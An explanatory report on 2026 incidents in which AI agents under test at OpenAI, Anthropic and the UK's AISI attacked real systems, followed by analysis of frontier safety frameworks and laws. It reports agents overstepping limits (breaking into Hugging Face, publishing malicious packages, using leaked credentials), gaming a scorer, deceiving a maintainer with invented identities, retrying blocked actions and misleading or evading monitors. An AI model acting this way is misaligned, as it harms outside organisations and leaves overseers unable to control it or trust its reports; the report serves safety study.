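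The investigation has limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the researchers say they noted any redaction important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The agreed scope excluded how OpenAI investigated the incident and what it planned to fix, so the account covers what the agents did much better than why staff failed to stop them.

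### Tasks that no model had solved

Agents were especially likely to act outside their permitted limits on tasks they couldn't complete. OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

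Some of the 198 tasks may be impossible because the specified flaw can't support a working attack, while others may be very hard. Agents were more likely to use the message board when they reasoned for longer, and OpenAI had let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow. OpenAI had also deliberately trained the model to be persistent, so it kept looking for other routes when the intended one failed.

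Accounts differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find the answers. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret text that proved success, but they expected the scorer to reject it unless they appeared to have obtained it by the intended method. On both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test they had been given.

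Anthropic's incidents followed a similar pattern. One research model began searching the internet after its target machine shut down automatically. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to quit. The quit command didn't work because of a fault in the harness, and the model tried seven more times later in the run.

Giving an agent a way to quit a broken task can make a large difference. Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where it found its target was gone, and told the model it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model quit within four turns every time. When Anthropic replayed the run from a later point, where the model was considering whether the internet was real, the model quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The option seems to work best before the agent has committed to another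 plan.

Agents can also face impossible tasks outside laboratories, since a missing file or an expired password can block ordinary work, and the user may not know. In May, an agent in training at OpenAI couldn't open the files linked to a spreadsheet it was filling in, so it tried to break through the package server to reach them. Letting agents give up, and rewarding them for doing so when a task really is blocked, would be an easy safeguard to add to commercial products too.

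### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. The review, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found three incidents involving six runs. In each incident, the prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside testing company's environment had left the connection open.

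Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used one security company's leaked credentials to get into that company's database. The research model broke into an unrelated organisation's application and stopped after recognising that the target was real.

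These attacks went unnoticed for months. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found it on 24 July. By its first report, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. A fourth incident, involving Opus 4.6, happened in January. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts of that incident, and it found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR.

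The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It is much better evidence than the first review, although it could still have missed an incident that left no sign of internet access or that Claude misjudged.

Rare behaviour like this is easy to miss by sampling. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. The behaviour occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so a random 1% sample would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

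In October, Anthropic disclosed some milder cases from its tests and internal use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
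- using link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic says the practical effects were minimal and considers the cases significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. In September, the company had argued that the behaviour in the four incidents was unlikely when nobody had told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The website cases matter because they are closer to ordinary work. Customers ask agents to fetch pages and submit forms every day.

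### AISI's test on the live internet

In a UK government test, the testers gave agents internet access, so the agents had no need to escape. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

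Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with Sol (3%) involved an unauthorised action. The runs were not fully independent, though, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. Most of the actions were also part of one sustained effort, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer and, when challenged, edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but says that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

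The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, and AISI contained it within about an hour of the first alert. That alert came from general network monitoring, which detected data leaving through an anonymity service. AISI had no dedicated monitoring of the exercise itself. An agent that sent its data by a less conspicuous route might have continued longer.

AISI also set no technical limits on whom the agents could contact and did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. It says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. OpenAI had disclosed its own incident on 21 July, four days before the first unauthorised action in AISI's test.

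### Would production safeguards have stopped the agents?

The companies' main defence is that these agents ran without the protections that customers get. Leaving those protections out was reasonable because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without restrictions. Both companies have since tested whether their normal safeguards would have helped.

OpenAI built a new test of how often a model compromises systems outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the agent ran with a production harness and its standing instructions. OpenAI also ran its automated reviewer, Auto-review, on records from the incident and reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. In normal use, separate classifiers would also have flagged the hacking tasks.

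These results are plausible but weak evidence. OpenAI designed the test after the incident and chose which records to examine. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates or say how many harmless actions Auto-review would have flagged. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims, because OpenAI's report was outside their scope. The Decoder reports that METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents before this one.

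Reducing each agent's chance of attacking a hundredfold can also leave a substantial risk when a company runs many agents. Suppose, using invented rates, that 2% of agents would attack outside systems in the test set-up and 0.02% would do so with production safeguards. Among 10,000 independent agents, the expected number of attackers falls from 200 to two, but there is still an 86% chance of at least one. In July, agents could share discoveries on the message board, so one agent's success could help hundreds of others.

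Anthropic has published more detail, including results that don't favour its products. In July, it said that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour. In September, Anthropic reported what happened when it ran several safeguards on the records of the first three incidents:

| Incident | Hacking classifiers | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor |
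|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Would have stopped it | 66% | Would probably have missed it |
| Opus 4.7 | Would have stopped it | 55% | Would have caught it |
| Research model | Would have stopped it | 7% | Would have caught it |

The classifiers did best, but their task was easy because the opening instructions, which triggered them, plainly described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic tested the agents' actions without those instructions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of the agents' turns, which is better evidence that they recognise an attack in progress. However, some of the October cases show that an agent can overstep with little or no hacking.

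Auto mode's 7% in the research model's case may reflect its instructions not to block legitimate security exercises, which the model's attack closely resembled. In the other two cases, a refusal wouldn't necessarily have ended the attack. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with auto mode's refusals, the model often tried a slightly different version of the blocked action. Anthropic expects that auto mode would still have stopped the model, but says it didn't test this enough to know how often the model would get through.

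More worryingly, the offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of the actions by Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. This supports the decision to hide the agent's explanations from auto mode's reviewer. Reading an agent's reasoning may help a monitor detect a stated plan to cheat, but it can also mislead the monitor when the agent is wrong about its situation.

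At OpenAI, the monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the people who investigated it correctly identified the test responsible but let the test continue. Missing production safeguards also don't explain this slow response. Customers who deploy agents face the same problem, because someone still has to decide what an alert means and have the authority to stop the agent.

### When a model thinks it is being tested

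In Anthropic's incidents, Claude treated the real internet as a test and did things that would have been acceptable only in a simulation. This differs from the common worry that a model will behave well in a safety test because it recognises the test, and then behave worse in real use.

Anthropic first described the incidents as more an operational failure than a model failure, since the prompts had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. Six weeks later, after investigating further, the company concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased. This change is a good reason to treat any company's first explanation of an incident as provisional.

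The strongest evidence comes from a test of Mythos 5 in which Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident, without the rest of the conversation. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for only about 1%. It could identify the evidence but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

Changing the model's stated view wasn't enough to change its actions. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the malicious package, with added signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. An unambiguous statement that the server was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, but in 22% of those replays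 it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

Reminders about the limits of the task also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a message telling it to interact only with the systems named in its task was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the same message came three turns earlier. Long tasks can run for hundreds of turns, so a limit stated once at the start may have little effect by the end, while a limit enforced by software doesn't weaken as the task goes on.

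Anthropic suggests that training may be partly responsible. Models learn in many artificial environments, including mock websites where nothing they do affects anyone. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the environment was simulated. Those environments were simulated, but this reasoning is dangerous if the model can't reliably tell a mock website from a real one.

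This makes the tests of newer models hard to interpret. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. If the targets were real, they might stop, or they might make the same mistake as Mythos 5 and carry on.

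OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). This raises the more familiar worry that a model may behave better when it suspects a test, in which case a good score will understate the risk in deployment. Test results may instead overstate the risk if a model behaves worse because it thinks nothing is real, provided it can recognise real systems when it encounters them.

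Testing is still useful in either case. Tests of a network limit are less vulnerable to this problem because a blocked connection stays blocked however the model interprets its situation. Tests of a model's willingness to cause harm depend much more on that interpretation. Records from actual use can help check those results, although the search for Anthropic's fourth incident shows that a company can easily overlook important records.

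### What has changed since

All three organisations have tightened their testing. Most of the changes correspond to a particular failure:

| Organisation | Main changes | Evidence published so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tighter network limits, stronger sandboxes, monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, round-the-clock alerts | An estimate that the new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |
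| Anthropic | A real-time monitor that blocks escape attempts and ends the task, stronger sandboxes, rules for outside testers | Tests on the incident records, a review of recent runs, and lower rates of overstepping by newer models in simulations |
| AISI | Finer network controls, real-time monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable | No test results in its incident report |

OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. That rule alone might not have changed the outcome on 27 June, when responders confirmed that the activity was real but saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also writing rules on which kinds of behaviour require escalation, and these address that decision more directly. Some other measures, including a tool to shut down tests quickly across the company, were still in development when OpenAI published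 the report.

Monitoring agents' reasoning should help with cases like the July intrusion, because OpenAI found that the models were very explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the scorer. OpenAI estimates that its new monitors would have caught the intrusion, but it based this on applying them to a case whose details were already known. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 suggests that such monitors will do worse when an agent's reasoning sounds innocent, so it helps that OpenAI's monitors also examine actions.

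Anthropic has new rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. By default, tests should have no internet access, and testers must check this before each one. They should also confirm that the task is solvable and state its limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone leaves a connection open. The statement "you do not have internet access" would then be false and may encourage the model to think that what it finds is simulated.

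Anthropic's new real-time monitor reliably caught the behaviour in the earlier incidents, but the company had built it with those incidents in mind. A review of recent internal tests is somewhat better evidence about the sandboxes. It found no case in which a model had broken through a sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems. It also found that models had exploited configuration mistakes, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

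Training also seems to have improved. Anthropic gave its models simulated coding tasks that they couldn't complete without crossing a sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic says it left some exercises in accepting failure out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Employees found the resulting version more usable. The company now calls the omission a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

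Anthropic nevertheless raised its stated estimate of the risk from misaligned models after the incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company said its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating, but that it had raised the rating because of its uncertainty.

None of these results establishes how well the new safeguards work against an agent that behaves in an unfamiliar way. The retrospective tests used known incidents, and the simulations had the weaknesses already described. In a stronger test, outside researchers would stage new escapes without warning the staff on duty, then measure how many the monitors caught and how long people took to stop them. The researchers would also count false alarms, since responders who see too many may dismiss a real warning.

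## How are frontier safety frameworks built?

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards they require. It lets a company settle these questions before it has a finished model to release. The leading frameworks concentrate on rare but enormous harms, such as biological attacks. They include some rules for powerful agents working inside AI companies, but leave most failures of customers' agents, including prompt injection and overeager actions, to ordinary product security.

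### From a feared harm to a release decision

The frameworks share a basic procedure. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the rules on biological weapons work roughly like this:

1. OpenAI names a severe harm and describes how it could happen. In this case, people with only basic technical training make a known biological weapon with a model's help.
2. It sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives such novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.
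3. It tests the model. Nobody can safely test whether a novice would finish a weapon, so the tests cover parts of the work, such as solving problems in the laboratory.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must protect it against misuse before release. It must also secure the model's weights, because a thief could remove the safeguards.
5. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Senior management makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

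The procedure depends on tests that reveal the model's full ability, so OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best available tools. It treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to improve the model's performance. It also chooses in advance which automated test scores to treat as signs that a model has reached a threshold, but the advisory group can look at other evidence or ask for longer studies. People inside the company therefore judge whether a model has reached a threshold.

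A company can also misjudge a model before formal tests begin. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### How the idea spread

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how that version matched capability levels with required protections, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put the next level's protections in place in time. OpenAI published its first framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

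Governments then took up the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish such frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies. Besides the three already named, they are Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. None is from mainland China. The list predates the 2026 revisions, so the number may now be higher.

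Anthropic made later versions of its framework less rigid. In October 2024, the company replaced tests fixed in advance with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also allowed six months between full assessments instead of three, because the shorter interval had led staff to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality. These changes are reasonable for a fast-changing technology, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has met its own standard.

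Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February 2026, now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide part alone. It argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, and that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on leading models.

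But any developer can make the same argument, so policies that rely on it may not restrain anyone in a close race. To address this, Anthropic proposes that outside bodies decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough.

### Three frameworks side by side

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. The latest published version of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

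| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined area for AI research and misalignment |
| Thresholds | Four, each with company plans and industry recommendations | "High" and "Critical" in each area | Critical capability levels, plus tracked levels in some areas |
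| Timing of assessments | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses of much more capable models | Before each covered release, and during development if a model may already pose a severe risk | Early-warning tests during a model's life |
| Outside review | Compulsory only in certain cases | When OpenAI thinks it is warranted and can arrange it | "Where required or appropriate" |
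| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior management, on the advisory group's recommendation | An internal governance body |

OpenAI's framework covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it also meets four other tests: there is a plausible route to the harm, the capability can be measured, the outcome wasn't possible with the tools of 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

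OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it didn't meet these criteria, and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation a few months later. The companies therefore disagree about both which dangers belong in a framework and how to handle them.

Two companies can define the same danger differently. Anthropic and OpenAI both worry that AI could speed up AI research until nobody can oversee it properly. One of Anthropic's tests is whether the rate of progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. For example, if computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, models gain by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At twice that rate, they would make two years of progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

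OpenAI's comparable test for "Critical" is met if developing a new generation of model takes one-fifth as long as it did in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. If both companies used the same baseline, progress at three times that pace would meet Anthropic's test but not OpenAI's. Each company also has an alternative test based on what its models can do. Anthropic's, for example, is whether they could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost.

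Anthropic revised its version of the threshold in July 2026 to clarify that AI doesn't meet it by keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. That is defensible, but it means AI could be doing much of the research without a model reaching this part of the threshold.

OpenAI's two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", differ mainly in when safeguards must be ready. A model at "High" needs safeguards before release and security controls during development. A model at "Critical" also needs safeguards against severe harm during development.

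Anthropic's plans are most specific for known chemical and biological weapons. It promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, controls on exemptions for trusted users, and continued searches for jailbreaks. For more advanced dangers, it mostly describes the argument a developer should be able to make and leaves the methods open. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as targets for public grading rather than firm commitments.

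Google DeepMind relies on safety cases, which are documented arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest revision, praises the revision's tracked levels and stricter security standard but criticizes the new governance section as thin.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has reached the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that readers would need to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, can also request a review.

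Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation can't depend entirely on AI companies for its success. But reviewers receive the report after Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and then have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may come too late to affect a release.

Companies sometimes allow more scrutiny than their frameworks require. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace and rules for settling disputes. OpenAI's framework doesn't oblige it to continue them.

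OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

Anthropic can likewise weigh the risk its models add to what rivals have already created. If that argument is a major part of a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must also approve the Risk Report. The company has also promised to delay models that reach the automated-research threshold if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety. Neither promise applies in a close race where even one of those competitors can't make that case, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

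Each company can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. Its board must approve changes after consulting the Trust. The company also publishes a record of what changed, so readers can see when a commitment has been weakened, but these rules don't prevent the company from weakening it.

### A Chinese framework for contrast

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer of open models, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark intolerable risk. A developer can deploy a model that stays below the yellow line with routine monitoring. If the model crosses the yellow line, the developer must strengthen safeguards and control deployment. If it crosses the red line, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both.

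The laboratory's risk areas include strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems, which are closer to agent failures than most of the American thresholds are. A release decision also matters more for an open model, because the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards.

### Following a hacking model to release

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, so its release shows how the framework applies at that level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given a general goal.

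On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

OpenAI then tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and it scored 100%. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this second test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

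When a model reaches the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 didn't contain that standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while continuing other work. It restarted that run on 28 August under new security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model two days later.

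The safeguards had to address both people misusing Astra and Astra itself acting without permission. Against misuse, OpenAI relied on stronger refusals and at first limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. To test whether models would act without permission, it gave them the hardest tasks from the exercise behind the Hugging Face break-in and planted tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did.

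That is a large improvement on a test that OpenAI designed for a known failure. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI argued that the test conditions were artificial and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. The framework doesn't set a failure rate that would have blocked the release, so the decision depended on how management weighed these findings.

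Anthropic would handle the same model differently, because its policy has no threshold for hacking. Staff would check Astra's abilities against the policy's four thresholds. Skill at breaking into systems would matter most for sabotage, since a misaligned model could use it to escape controls. The Risk Report must cover at least the four thresholds, so staff could add cyberattacks to it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would then make what the policy calls "the ultimate determination", and could hold the model back, though no hacking result would require them to.

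Anthropic still runs classifiers against hacking in its products. It also covers cyberattacks in a separate document, which it wrote to meet California's legal requirements.

Google DeepMind would assess the model against a critical capability level for cyberattacks. Early-warning tests should flag the model before it reaches that level, and Google DeepMind (2025) says that it applies some safeguards before then too. The decisive step is approval of the safety case. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that an internal body must approve a safety case before any model goes into broad release.

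All three routes end with a decision inside the company. OpenAI's has the clearest stopping point, but for Astra, OpenAI wrote the standard for passing it only after the model existed.

### What the frameworks leave to product security

None of Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds concerns prompt injection, because thresholds describe what a model can do, whereas an injection exploits a model's failure to distinguish whose instructions it should follow. Losses from injection are also usually too small to qualify. If one planted instruction stole $500 from each of 100,000 users, the total would be $50 million, less than a thousandth of the damage that OpenAI's framework defines as severe.

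Injection could still matter indirectly, because an attacker who hijacked an agent with Critical hacking ability might get help that the agent's safeguards were meant to deny. But OpenAI's summary of Astra's safety covers injection under browsing and office work, separately from the Critical hacking finding.

A capability test also wouldn't flag overeager actions, such as deleting the wrong database, which can do harm without requiring any unusual ability. OpenAI's framework considers such behaviour later, once a model has a High or Critical capability and OpenAI must report on its safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI can argue in that report that the model reliably follows instructions, "even when vague", and that those instructions rule out severe harm. An agent's habit of exceeding its instructions is evidence against that safeguard, although the framework doesn't list the habit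 as a danger by itself.

This makes the protection uneven. A model with weak hacking and biological skills can stay below every threshold and still wipe a customer's files. Product teams provide the checks on such actions. For example, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), the company gives its always-on agents, called dots, their own workspaces, lets users set rules for them, and runs a separate check before they act.

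The frameworks address agents used inside AI companies more fully. OpenAI's applies to major new agents even if only employees use them, and it requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in hacking ability. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets. The company mainly worries that such a system could secretly influence how it trains the system's successors or tests their safety. In 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

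The 2026 containment failures exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which had concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and didn't cover every test in which a model used tools. OpenAI now monitors all such training and tests for models at least as capable as Sol. This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it covers, so a company under pressure has an incentive to cut back unless a rule prevents it. OpenAI has promised to write these safeguards into a revised framework.

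OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, is a possible model for such a revision. It arranges safeguards by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. Rules organised this way could apply to an agent because of what it can access, even if its measured abilities fall below a threshold.

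### What the law now requires

Company frameworks were voluntary at first, but they became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, as GovAI notes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers can choose to show compliance by following the EU's Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter covers the most capable models.

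| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Harms | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation |
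| Main duties | Publish the framework, follow it, review it yearly and explain major changes within 30 days | Write and follow a framework, give it to the EU's AI Office, and report on each model before release |
| Reporting incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

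California lets developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, then holds them to what they wrote. This makes existing promises harder to ignore, but it can also discourage new ones, because each promise is another that a company could be found to have violated. The European approach gives the regulator more say. Signatories must define an acceptable level of risk in advance and keep a model off the market if it exceeds that level, and the AI Office can examine whether their reasoning is adequate.

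The best-known frameworks may not be the ones that regulators enforce. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses its legal duties in other documents as well. One reason for the separate documents is that the rules and the companies' frameworks define serious risks differently. California's threshold of $1 billion in damage is at most a hundredth of what OpenAI's better-known framework counts as severe, and the European code covers manipulation, which that framework leaves out.

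A company's voluntary policy may still have legal consequences. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which could apply to claims in a voluntary policy as well as in the framework the law requires. The law's effect will depend largely on how California enforces it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

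The Californian law is most relevant to agents that AI companies use internally. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of that risk. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Neither the Californian law nor the European chapter would normally cover an agent deleting a customer's database, so the customer would have to rely on contracts, general law and backups.

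## How are the frameworks assessed, and are they followed?

Assessing a frontier safety framework means asking whether it contains good commitments, whether the company keeps them, and whether keeping them reduces risk. Reviewers can answer the first question by comparing the published text with a list of criteria. To answer the second, they need dated records of what the company tested, which safeguards it had in place and who approved a release, and someone outside the company has to be able to check those records. To answer the third, they need to compare what happened with what would have happened without the framework.

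Researchers have studied the frameworks' texts closely and found them vague. Outsiders can only partly check whether companies follow them. In 2026, companies paused training several times, but more because of incidents and executives' judgement than because of any threshold.

### How researchers score the text

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They did the work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. On each criterion, a framework scores from 0%, if the company doesn't mention the matter, to 100%. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

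One criterion is whether the company has stated, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area, such as an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks or a number of deaths for biological weapons. Meta scored 75% because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI scored 50%. It set a limit for misuse, at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

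One researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored governance. Two more then checked the reasoning and whether the first two had scored all companies consistently. The final score is a weighted average, with more weight on the criteria the researchers considered more important.

Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best text any company had published on each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting what others have already published.

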